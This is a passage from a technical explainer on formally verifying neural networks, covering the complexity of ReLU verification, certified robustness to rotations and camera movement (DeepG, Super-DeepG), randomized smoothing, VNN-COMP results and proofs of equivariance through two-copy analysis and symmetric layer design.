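This is zero only when r is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether the sum can reach 3 while all the extra outputs are zero therefore solves the puzzle. Because the network is only modestly larger than the puzzle, a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

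Proving that no violation exists is *coNP-complete*, because it is the complement of finding one, which is NP-complete. An engineer can easily check a violation once it is found, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would always let the engineer confirm that there are none.

Until recently, computer scientists could say that verification must take exponential time in the worst case, provided that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle in less than exponential time. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n variables. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof also passed a machine check in Lean, and that P versus NP, the question of whether NP problems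 have fast solutions, remains open.

Verifiers won't become much faster as a direct result. Ignoring constant factors, dividing n by √log n reduces the exponent to about a third for a thousand variables and about a quarter for a million. Translating a verification problem into 3-SAT also makes it larger, which can cancel the gain. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the computer scientist Ryan Williams calls the refutation a theoretical result that could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas.

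ReLU networks are hard to verify because of their ReLU units. Without them, the network would be a single linear formula, and a computer could find violations in polynomial time by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero. If 50 units could do either, there would be up to 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations, each with its own linear formula. Verifiers try to rule out many combinations at once, but the worst case remains hard.

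A requirement that covers a narrower range of inputs usually leaves fewer units undecided. The proof of Bollig's swap requirement needed only two formulas for inputs between 1 and 10, and extending the range to 100 adds a third. For the same reason, a verifier may prove that a network is stable under tiny changes to one photograph but run out of time when the requirement covers every photograph.

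For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in principle decide any property that Bollig's specification language can express. If the networks may also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, the question of whether such an algorithm exists is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which Bollig lists as unsolved. A verifier can still prove some properties of these networks by bounding each activation function between straight lines.

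## Proving invariance over a range of transformations

To prove that the pedestrian classifier gives one photograph the same label at every rotation from −3 to 3 degrees, a verifier has to consider all the angles at once. It computes a set of images guaranteed to contain every rotated version of the photograph, then tries to prove that the network gives every image in the set the same label.

### One pixel as a function of the angle

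Software rotates an image by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it calculates which point of the original ends up there and reads the brightness at that point. With the centre of the image at (0, 0) and a rotation by θ, the pixel at (i, j) takes its value from the point

(i·cos θ + j·sin θ, −i·sin θ + j·cos θ).

This point usually lies between pixels. *Bilinear interpolation* then takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, weighting each by (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

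Take a pixel 57 places to the right of the centre. Since 57 × sin 1° = 0.99, each degree of rotation moves the point it reads from by almost exactly one row. The sideways movement is negligible for small angles. Suppose the brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2 in the pixel's own row, 0.8 in the next row and 0.4 in the row after that. If we round to one row per degree, the pixel's value is

p(θ) = 0.2 + 0.6θ for angles from 0 to 1 degree

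p(θ) = 1.2 − 0.4θ for angles from 1 to 2 degrees.

The pixel's value rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.4, with a kink where the point crosses a row. Each of the other pixels has its own curve, with kinks at other angles.

### Two lines around the curve

Verifiers can't easily carry such curves through a network, so they enclose each one between two straight lines. The difficulty is to be sure that the lines hold at every angle, including those nobody sampled. DeepG, a method that Balunovic, Baader and colleagues published in 2019, solved this in three steps, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe in detail. For the upper line of our pixel, the steps are:

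1. Sample a few angles and find the line that lies above all the samples with the smallest average gap. At 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 degrees, the pixel is 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the best line is 0.45 + 0.1θ. This line is wrong at 1 degree, where it gives 0.55 and the pixel is 0.8.
2. Find a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. The pixel's slope is 0.6 or −0.4 and the line's slope is 0.1, so the gap between them changes by at most 0.5 per degree.
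3. Correct the line. Divide the range into two halves, whose midpoints are 0.5 and 1.5 degrees. The pixel lies exactly on the line at both midpoints, and no angle is more than 0.5 degrees from one of them, so the pixel can rise at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 above the line. Raising the line by 0.25 gives 0.7 + 0.1θ, which holds at every angle.

The same steps give the lower line 0.2 + 0.1θ, which needs no correction. For all angles from 0 to 2 degrees, therefore,

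0.2 + 0.1θ ≤ p(θ) ≤ 0.7 + 0.1θ.

The corrected upper line just touches the peak at 1 degree. For real images, the Lipschitz constant is usually an overestimate, which makes the line higher than necessary. Dividing the range more finely in the third step reduces the excess.

The verifier now has the set of all images in which every pixel lies between its two lines for some angle in the range. This set contains every rotated version of the photograph, but also many images that no rotation produces. For example, at 2 degrees our pixel is 0.4, but the lines allow any value from 0.4 to 0.9.

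### Carrying the bounds through the network

Suppose a tiny classifier looks only at this pixel and computes two scores:

pedestrian = 0.5 − 0.25p

background = ReLU(p − 0.55)

According to the two lines, p lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so the input of the ReLU, z = p − 0.55, lies between −0.35 and 0.35. It can be negative or positive, so the verifier has to enclose the ReLU between lines as well. The graph of a ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so the straight line that joins its two end points lies above it. For an input between a negative number l and a positive number u, this gives

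ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l),

which is 0.5z + 0.175 here. Either the line 0 or the line z can serve as the lower bound, since a ReLU never falls below either. If the input had the same sign throughout, the ReLU would itself be a straight line and the verifier wouldn't need an enclosure.

Substituting backwards gives bounds in terms of the angle:

background ≤ 0.5(p − 0.55) + 0.175 = 0.5p − 0.1 ≤ 0.25 + 0.05θ ≤ 0.35

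pedestrian ≥ 0.5 − 0.25(0.7 + 0.1θ) = 0.325 − 0.025θ ≥ 0.275

This method is called *bound propagation*. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats it layer by layer. A weighted sum of straight lines is also a straight line, and each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative loosens the bounds a little.

Some verifiers use only a lowest and a highest value for each pixel, which takes less computation but ignores how pixels vary together. Suppose two pixels both follow 0.2 + 0.6θ as θ goes from 0 to 1 degree, and a unit subtracts one from the other. The result is 0 at every angle, and bounds that are linear in θ give exactly that. Intervals only place each pixel between 0.2 and 0.8, so they can only bound the difference between −0.6 and 0.6.

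At the end, the verifier checks whether the lower bound of the correct class exceeds the upper bound of every other class. Here 0.275 is less than 0.35, so the check fails.

### Why the answer is "unknown"

The tiny classifier is in fact right at every angle from 0 to 2 degrees. The pixel's brightness never exceeds 0.8, where the pedestrian score is 0.3 and the background score is 0.25. The background scores higher only if the brightness exceeds 0.84, which the lines allow but no rotation in the range produces. A failed check can therefore mean either that the network fails or that the enclosure is too wide, so the verifier has to return "unknown". It can return "violated" only if it finds an angle at which the network gives the rotated photograph a different label.

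If the range is split at 1 degree, the pixel's value follows a single straight line in each half, so the upper and lower lines coincide with it and p is at most 0.8. The pedestrian score is then at least 0.3 and the background score at most 0.25, so the check succeeds in both halves.

No split can fall on the kinks of thousands of pixels at once, but a narrower piece contains fewer kinks, and each curve within it is closer to a straight line. Narrower pieces take more computation because the verifier has to succeed on every one. Halving the width doubles the number of pieces for a rotation and quadruples it for a shift, which has a horizontal and a vertical part. A verifier can also split an undecided ReLU into two cases, one for negative inputs and one for positive inputs. Splitting repeatedly until each case is settled or time runs out is called *branch and bound*.

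### From DeepG to Super-DeepG

DeepG's lines are tight but slow to compute. It solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel to find the line, then refines the correction by repeatedly splitting whichever part of the range has the worst bound. Each split depends on the one before, so the method is poorly suited to graphics cards.

Cohen and colleagues built a tool called Super-DeepG that replaces both procedures. They prove that the best line always touches at least one sample, because a line that touched none could move closer to all of them. The program can therefore try each sample in turn and calculate the best slope through it with a formula. For the correction, it divides the range into equal parts and evaluates them all in one pass. A graphics card can do this for all pixels at the same time.

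The comparison of the two tools used 100 images per dataset and the same networks that DeepG's developers had used. An image counts as "certified" if the network labels it correctly and the tool proved that the label holds over the whole range.

| Images and transformation | Width of pieces | Correct before transformation | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
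|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation from −30 to 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, rotation from −30 to 30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation from −10 to 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling by up to 1% | 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 | 0.83 |
| MNIST, shift by up to one pixel each way | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461 | 1.34 |

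Super-DeepG's largest speed-up over DeepG, 526 times, is for images of digits, with the rotation range split into one-degree pieces. The speed-up comes partly from the mathematics and partly from the hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. The hardware difference hardly matters to a user choosing between the tools, because DeepG can't use a GPU.

The two rows for rotated digits show the effect of splitting the range more finely. With 6-degree pieces, the tool left 12 correctly classified digits unproved. With 1-degree pieces it certified all 12, so none of them was a failure of the network. The nine CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly but neither tool could certify may be failures of the network or invariant cases that the tools couldn't prove, and the certified share doesn't distinguish between the two.

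Instead of narrowing the pieces, a verifier can enclose each curve more tightly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses bent lines made of several straight segments. With 6-degree pieces, this method certified 91% of the digits, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG, but took 28 seconds per image. One-degree pieces with straight lines gave a better result in less than half a second.

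Looser enclosures did badly on ordinary networks. FGV, a very fast tool that uses intervals, certified at most 23% of the rotated CIFAR-10 images, even when Cohen and colleagues cut the range into ten million pieces. FGV works much better on networks trained for this kind of proof. On one such CIFAR-10 network, both tools certified 63% in about a second per image.

The share of certified images also falls on harder datasets. On TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, a network without special training classified 59% of the test images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. So far the tool handles only classifiers. The Airbus and ONERA team wants to verify runway detectors and names object detection as the next step.

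### When the camera turns or moves

A camera that tilts sideways rotates the picture, but a camera that turns to the left or right changes the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method of bent lines to such changes. A homography is the formula that relates two views of a flat surface. When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance a from the centre takes its value from the horizontal position

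f · (f·sin ψ + a·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 30 and a turn of 5 degrees, a pixel 10 places right of the centre reads from a point 3.0 pixels further right, and one 10 places left of the centre from a point 2.8 pixels further right. In a plain shift, both distances would be the same.

The division makes perspective harder to handle than rotation, because the position would grow without limit if the denominator reached zero. In these experiments the denominator can't reach zero for turns of less than 72 degrees, so for small turns a Lipschitz constant exists and the rest of the method works as before. The formula for turning a camera on the spot holds for any scene. If the camera also moves, the formulas require a flat subject, such as a traffic sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it.

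Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the percentage of cases in which their verifier proved that a correct label stays the same.

| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tipping up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
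| Moving forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Moving sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Moving vertically | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Some of the remaining cases are timeouts rather than failures. The verifier ran out of time in none of the 600 MNIST cases, 2 of the CIFAR-10 cases and 178 of the traffic-sign cases. The published figures do not break the 178 down by movement, so timeouts could in principle explain the zero for roll. They can't explain all the zeros, because the verifier finished without a proof in the other 422 traffic-sign cases.

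Timeouts matter even more when comparing networks. For yaw, the verifier proved 7% of cases and timed out on 1% for the CIFAR-10 network in the table, while for a wider network it proved 6% and timed out on 50%. With more time, it might prove up to 56% for the wider network but at most 8% for the other, so the similar proved percentages don't show that the two networks are equally weak.

A violation that the verifier finds may not be a real failure. The verifier is *complete*, which means that with enough time it always determines whether the enclosed set contains an image that the network labels differently. But that image may be one that no camera movement produces, such as one with the pixel brighter than 0.84. Before reporting a violation, an engineer should look for an actual angle at which the label changes.

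The 61% for digits here isn't directly comparable with Super-DeepG's 98% over a much wider range, even though roll is exactly an image rotation, because the networks differ and Super-DeepG split its range into one-degree pieces. Durand and colleagues mention splitting as the usual remedy for large ranges. Without it, the share they prove for yaw on MNIST falls from 76% for a range of 1 degree to 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10, probably partly because the enclosures are wider.

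The result also depends on how the software fills the empty border. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, invariance was proved for 34% of images with a black border and 42% with a mirrored copy of the picture's edge.

They also trained a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree, even though the training data included images rotated by up to 10 degrees. Training on rotated images may make a network more stable on average without making it stable enough to certify.

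### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* avoids analyzing the network's weights by taking a vote over randomly transformed copies of the input. In a simple version for rotation, a program makes 1,000 copies of each picture, rotates each by a random angle between −10 and 10 degrees, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common label.

Suppose the network outputs "pedestrian" at 80% of the angles in that range. If the camera tilts by 3 degrees, the range shifts by 3 degrees and overlaps the old one by 17 of its 20 degrees. At most 3/20 = 15% of the votes can change, so at least 65% are still for "pedestrian" and the label stays the same.

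The program doesn't have access to the true share of 80%, only to a sample in which 800 of 1,000 random copies got this label. With 99.9% confidence, the exact bound used for test results then gives a true share of at least about 76%, and therefore at least 61% after the tilt. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky draw of angles could make the share look higher than it is. A complete argument must also allow for the blur from interpolation.

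Smoothing needs no access to the weights and works for networks far too large for bound propagation. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the car has to run the network 1,000 times for every picture. Cohen and colleagues rejected smoothing for aircraft because they need a guarantee that holds with certainty.

### What general verifiers can do

Geometric tools such as Super-DeepG compute the enclosure, and a general verifier does the rest. The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared general verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown"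 or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The 94% of tasks that α,β-CROWN settled is not an estimate for other networks, because almost a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. The share settled also doesn't depend on network size alone. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 tasks for an image network with 138 million weights, though some of those tasks let only a single pixel vary. It settled only 123 of 200 tasks for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each.

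Three benchmarks are close to the requirements of a camera system:

- In MetaRoom, a camera in a room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The best programs proved 93 of the 100 tasks and found counterexamples for 6. Covering the range from −3 to 3 degrees with pieces of that size would take about 12,000 proofs per picture.
- In the traffic-sign benchmark, the pixels may change slightly in brightness. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 tasks, and no program proved a single one. Durand and colleagues took their traffic-sign network from this competition, which makes it more likely that their zeros reflect a real weakness.
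- In a benchmark on distribution shift, a second network slants handwritten digits, and the verifier analyses it together with the classifier. Several programs settled all 72 tasks. Engineers could treat snow the same way, within the limits of what the second network can draw.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in its output. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for proofs. In the benchmark with vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks. The designers had already removed the pictures they could find counterexamples for, so a program that always answered "proved" might have scored just as well. The organisers hope that verifiers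 will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer can run a second, independently written verifier on the same property.

### Which images a proof covers

Each of these proofs covers every angle in the range, but only for one particular image, so engineers have to choose the images as carefully for a proof as for a test.

Proof and random sampling work well together. If a verifier certifies 300 randomly drawn photographs, the usual 1% bound covers failures at any angle in the range, not just at the tested angles. If the verifier returns "unknown" for some photographs, the tester can count them as failures or split the range further and try again.

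## Proving a symmetry for every input, or building it in

Certificates for 300 photographs don't cover any others. A requirement such as Bollig's swap requirement applies to every input in a region, so its proof has to compare two runs of the network across all those inputs. Developers can also design the network so that the symmetry holds whatever weights training produces, so a short argument about each layer replaces most of that proof.

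### A function that should be zero

For the requirement F(g(x)) = g'(F(x)), define

H(x) = F(g(x)) − g'(F(x)).

The size of H is the equivariance error, so the proof has to show that H is zero, or within the tolerance, throughout the region. To build H, an engineer feeds x to one copy of the network and g(x) to another, applies g' to the output for x, and subtracts one result from the other. Swaps, mirroring and quarter-turns only move numbers to new positions, so g is a layer whose weights are all 0 or 1. H is then one larger network with the single input x, and a general verifier can check the range of its output.

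Bollig's exact maximum is a convenient example. Two of its three ReLU units only pass on the second input, because ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) = b, so the network simplifies to

F(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

Here g swaps a and b, and g' does nothing:

H(a, b) = ReLU(b − a) + a − ReLU(a − b) − b.

If a is at least b, the first ReLU is zero and the second is a − b, so H = a − (a − b) − b = 0. If a is less than b, the first ReLU is b − a and the second is zero, so H = (b − a) + a − b = 0. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, so H is always zero.

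Training rarely produces weights this exact. Suppose the ReLU has a weight of 1.01 instead of 1, so that F(a, b) = 1.01·ReLU(a − b) + b. Both cases now give H = 0.01(b − a). Exact invariance fails, since F(1, 0) = 1.01 and F(0, 1) = 1. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so |H| is at most 0.01. A tolerance of 0.01 is provable on that square, and no smaller tolerance holds. For inputs between 0 and 100, the smallest provable tolerance rises to 1.

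### Why two copies cost more than one

Two copies have twice as many ReLUs, so 50 undecided units become 100, and the number of combinations rises from 2^50 to as many as 2^100.

The bounds also become looser if the verifier ignores how the copies are related. If it analyses each copy of the exact maximum separately, with inputs between 0 and 1, each output lies between 0 and 1, so it can only bound H between −1 and 1. Propagating bounds in terms of a and b, with the usual line above each ReLU and a line of slope 0.5 below it, narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. To prove that H is zero, the verifier has to split the square into a ≥ b and a < b. One split makes both ReLUs linear because their inputs are exact opposites, but units in a deep network are seldom related so simply.

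*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that tracks the difference between the two runs at every neuron. The constants added in a weighted sum cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, so the differences in one layer determine those in the next. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. Suppose a unit's input lies between −5 and 5 in both runs, but the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. Bounding each run separately would allow the outputs to differ by up to 5, while tracking the difference limits the gap to 0.1. If the final bound is too loose, SABRE picks a neuron and analyzes the cases where its difference is positive and negative separately.

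SABRE was tested on *global robustness*, which requires that any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε in each number give outputs that differ by at most δ. This isn't a symmetry, but it also compares two outputs, so its proof must also consider two runs of the network. SABRE first tries an older tool, RaVeN, and splits only the problems RaVeN can't solve. The table counts problems solved at either step.

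| Task | Neurons | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 109 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 42 |

That is 319 of 817 problems, or 39%, with time limits between 7 minutes and 2 hours for each. For the image networks, the region included only versions of one picture in which no pixel's brightness changed by more than 12 of 256 levels. These results do not come close to a proof about all photographs of pedestrians.

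Symmetries may be harder still, because tracking differences neuron by neuron helps most when the two inputs are close together, and x and g(x) can be far apart. In the maximum example, the ReLU receives a − b in one run and b − a in the other. On the unit square, those two values can differ by as much as 2, even though the network's outputs are equal.

### Dividing the region into linear pieces

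*Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that if g and g' are linear, H is linear on pieces of the input region, just as a ReLU network is. For max(a, b), the two pieces are a ≥ b and a < b. Linear programming finds the largest and smallest values of H on each piece.

The method finds these pieces by branch and bound. It always splits the piece with the widest gap between its lower and upper bounds on H, so it subdivides the region only where needed. Duan and colleagues prove that, given enough time, this procedure decides both exact equivariance and equivariance within a tolerance. A successful proof is a list of pieces with a bound for each, which a separate program could check.

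The method covers convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, but not attention, the core operation in transformers. The paper's equivariance experiments are sampled tests on small networks, so they don't show how large a network the method could handle when proving equivariance over a whole region of inputs.

### Reordering many inputs

Bollig writes permutation invariance as a formula: for every input x, there is an output y that the network returns for every reordering of x. In the formula for equivariance, the output is reordered to match the input. Both formulas have one clause for each possible order, so each has 3,628,800 clauses when x has ten elements.

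An engineer can prove that the order of ten inputs doesn't affect a network's output without checking every reordering. Any reordering is a series of swaps between neighbours, and ten inputs have nine neighbouring pairs. If none of these nine swaps changes the output at any point in the region, no reordering does. Each swap starts from the result of the last one, so the swaps must keep every point inside the region. They do if, for example, every input has the same permitted range.

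If each swap is proven only to within a tolerance, the errors can add up over several swaps. Reversing ten inputs takes 45 neighbouring swaps, so a proven tolerance of 0.01 per swap guarantees only that the reversal changes the output by at most 0.45. An engineer who needs a tighter limit has to prove it for the reversal directly or prove a much smaller tolerance for each swap.

### Building the symmetry into the layers

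If every layer is equivariant, the whole network is too. For two layers,

F₂(F₁(g(x))) = F₂(g₁(F₁(x))) = g₂(F₂(F₁(x))),

where g₁ and g₂ are the corresponding transformations of the two layers' outputs. A ReLU processes each number separately, so it can't disturb a transformation that only moves numbers around. Designers therefore only have to make the weighted sums equivariant, which they usually do by *weight sharing*, using the same weight in several places.

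For reordering, Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025), in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, give the general form of an equivariant layer with one number per item:

output i = p·vᵢ + q·(v₁ + … + vₙ) + r.

Suppose a layer computes each output as p times the matching input, plus q times the sum of all inputs, plus r. With p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0, the input (1, 2, 3) gives (8, 10, 12), and (3, 1, 2) gives (12, 8, 10). Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, because the sum stays the same and each input's own term moves with it. An unrestricted layer with ten inputs and ten outputs has 110 weights and constants, while this one has three.

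Convolution shares weights between positions. A convolutional layer on a signal computes

yᵢ = b + Σ wₖ·xᵢ₊ₖ, summed over k,

where positions wrap round at the ends. Shift the signal one place to the right, so that x'ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁. The new output is

y'ᵢ = b + Σ wₖ·x'ᵢ₊ₖ = b + Σ wₖ·xᵢ₋₁₊ₖ = yᵢ₋₁.

The output has also moved one place to the right, which proves that convolution commutes with the shift for every signal and every choice of weights. The proof works because wₖ depends on the distance k but not on the position i, unlike the weights of a dense layer. The moving average in the first section is the special case with two weights of ½. The proof for pictures is the same, but with two indices.

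A *group convolution* extends this to rotations. The layer applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart, and keeps the four results as separate maps. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn rotates each map and moves it to the next orientation's place. Later layers share weights in a way that preserves this pattern, and taking the maximum over all positions and orientations at the end gives an invariant score.

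### Symmetry without special layers

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) also lists methods that don't change the layers. *Group averaging* runs an ordinary network on every transformed version of the input and averages the results. In the maximum example with the weight of 1.01, averaging over both input orders gives (1.01 + 1) / 2 = 1.005 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output is exactly invariant, though still not the correct maximum of 1. For equivariance, the program undoes the input transformation g' on each output before averaging.

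Averaging over four quarter-turns takes four runs per picture. For rotations through any angle, a program can average over only a sample of angles, so the invariance is approximate. *Frame averaging* reduces the number of runs by choosing a small set of transformations that depends on the input. For a molecule, the program can line up the main axes of the atoms' arrangement with the coordinate axes, which leaves only a few orientations to average over.

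A program can also bring every input into one standard pose before running the network, which then needs to run only once. For the maximum, the program could put the larger number first, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become (1, 0) and give 1.01. But if the longest axis of a cloud of points sets the pose, a tiny movement in a nearly round cloud can change which axis is longest. The standard pose then turns by a large angle, and the output may jump. A tester should look for such jumps, since an invariance test won't reveal them.

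### What breaks the guarantee

A layer with a *stride* of 2 computes its output only at every second position. Keeping every second number of (2, 8, 4, 6) gives (2, 4). If the signal shifts by one place to (6, 2, 8, 4), the result is (6, 8), which isn't a shifted copy of (2, 4). A shift by two places gives (4, 6, 2, 8), and the result is (4, 2), which is (2, 4) shifted by one place. Duan and colleagues state the general rule that the guarantee covers only shifts by whole multiples of the total stride, which is the product of the strides of all the layers.

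Three layers with a stride of 2 have a total stride of 8. A tester who shifts pictures only by 8, 16 and 24 pixels would find no violation, even though a shift of 1 pixel could change the answer. ResNet-50 has a total stride of 32, so the guarantee covers only one in 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts. That helps explain why one-pixel shifts changed its answer so often in Shifman and Weiss's tests.

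Padding breaks the proof near the border, where positions don't wrap round and zeros replace the picture in the network's input. After two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each value depends on pixels up to 2 places away, so a comparison for a one-pixel shift is safe if it leaves out 3 pixels along each edge. On a 32 × 32 picture, that keeps 26 × 26 = 676 of 1,024 positions. The formula printed by Duan and colleagues would leave out only 1 pixel along each edge, because it subtracts the padding from the filter's reach, but their proof requires that no value in the comparison depend on the padding, so the larger margin is correct. In a deep network, every value may depend on the whole picture, in which case the proof doesn't hold at any position.

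Their test of a small CIFAR-10 network shows the effect on the final answer. The network has two convolutional layers with a stride of 1 and then averages over all positions, including those at the border. When they shifted 100 pictures by one pixel in each of eight directions, the predicted class stayed the same in 85% of cases. They attribute the failures to padding, but each shift also replaced a row or column of the picture with grey, which may explain some of them. The 85% is uncertain because the paper counts 58 failures, which would be only 7% of 800 runs rather than 15%.

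Rounding leaves a small error even when a network's symmetry is mathematically exact. Duan and colleagues tested a graph network for 34 people in a karate club, where renumbering the people should only renumber the outputs. Over 50 random renumberings, the largest error they measured was 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error this small can still change a classifier's label when a score lies almost exactly on the threshold.

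### Inputs that a design cannot tell apart

Building in a symmetry can leave a network unable to distinguish inputs that the symmetry doesn't require it to treat alike. Many graph networks repeatedly combine each node's value with those of its neighbours. However it is trained, such a network can't distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate rings of three, because every node has two identical neighbours in both cases. The symmetry doesn't require the same answer for both graphs, since no renumbering of the nodes turns one into the other.

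Pacini and colleagues prove that an invariant network ending in ordinary fully connected layers can approximate every continuous function that gives equal outputs to any inputs that networks of that design always map to the same output. The corresponding result holds for equivariant networks that are deep enough or have suitable output layers. These results apply to finite groups that permute positions, and they assume that layers can be as wide as necessary. In practice, adding depth or changing the final layer can sometimes improve poor accuracy without giving up the symmetry.

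### Whether a symmetric network needs symmetric layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under certain conditions, if a network is equivariant as a whole, then every layer is also equivariant for some transformation of the numbers inside the network.

The main condition is *identifiability*, which means that two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ in a trivial way, such as the numbering of the hidden units. If we rearrange the first-layer weights of a mirror-invariant network so that the layer responds to each picture as it used to respond to the picture's mirror image, the network still computes the same function. Identifiability then implies that the rearranged weights are the old ones with the hidden units renumbered. Mirroring the picture therefore has the same effect on the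 first hidden layer as renumbering its units, which is what it means for that layer to be equivariant. The same argument works for the later layers.

Bollig's maximum network shows why the condition matters. Its hidden units compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b). The inputs (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) both give the hidden values (0, 1, 0). After swapping, (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). No transformation can turn the same hidden values into two different results, so the first layer isn't equivariant even though the network is exactly invariant. ReLU networks allow this because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which lets them pass a number through unchanged and write the same function in several ways. With a fourth hidden unit, the maximum also has a symmetric form:

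max(a, b) = ½·[ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b)].

Swapping a and b now exchanges the first two units and leaves the other two unchanged. Nobody has proved that every equivariant ReLU network can be rewritten like this. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for tanh, a large family of sigmoid-like functions, and high powers. The theorem doesn't cover networks with skip connections, which let data bypass a layer, so it excludes most current image networks and transformers. Its proof also doesn't apply to Deep Sets or equivariant graph networks.

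Shahverdi and colleagues also looked for the effect in small classifiers and autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) trained on CIFAR-10. In the second half of training, they penalised differences between the outputs for a picture and its mirror image. In the tanh networks, most first-layer filters became symmetric or acquired a mirrored partner. The team then fitted a linear transformation between the hidden values before and after mirroring, and measured the remaining error relative to the size of the values.

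| Hidden values | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 2.9% | 40% | 7.7% | 19% |
| After the second weighted sum | 2.2% | 11% | 5.4% | 6.4% |

The GELU networks have large errors after one layer and much smaller ones after the next weighted sum. This fits the theory, because GELU satisfies the same identity as ReLU, and a network needs a second weighted sum to use that identity. These errors are for random noise inputs and may differ on photographs.

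The theorem means that developers can insist on equivariant layers without excluding any exactly equivariant network of the kinds it covers. But they still have to choose which transformation of the hidden units to build in, for example how many filters should be symmetric and how many should come in mirrored pairs. The theorem could also help with two-copy proofs. If mirroring the input renumbers the hidden units, a verifier can compare each unit in one copy with its renumbered partner in the other, instead of with the same unit, and the differences should be close to zero.

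### Built-in or learned symmetry

Developers can instead train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data. Dong and colleagues describe a recent shift towards this approach, which is easy to implement and works with standard, highly optimised architectures. A prominent example is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Its developers removed the module that handled rotations by design in AlphaFold 2 and trained the network on randomly rotated structures instead.

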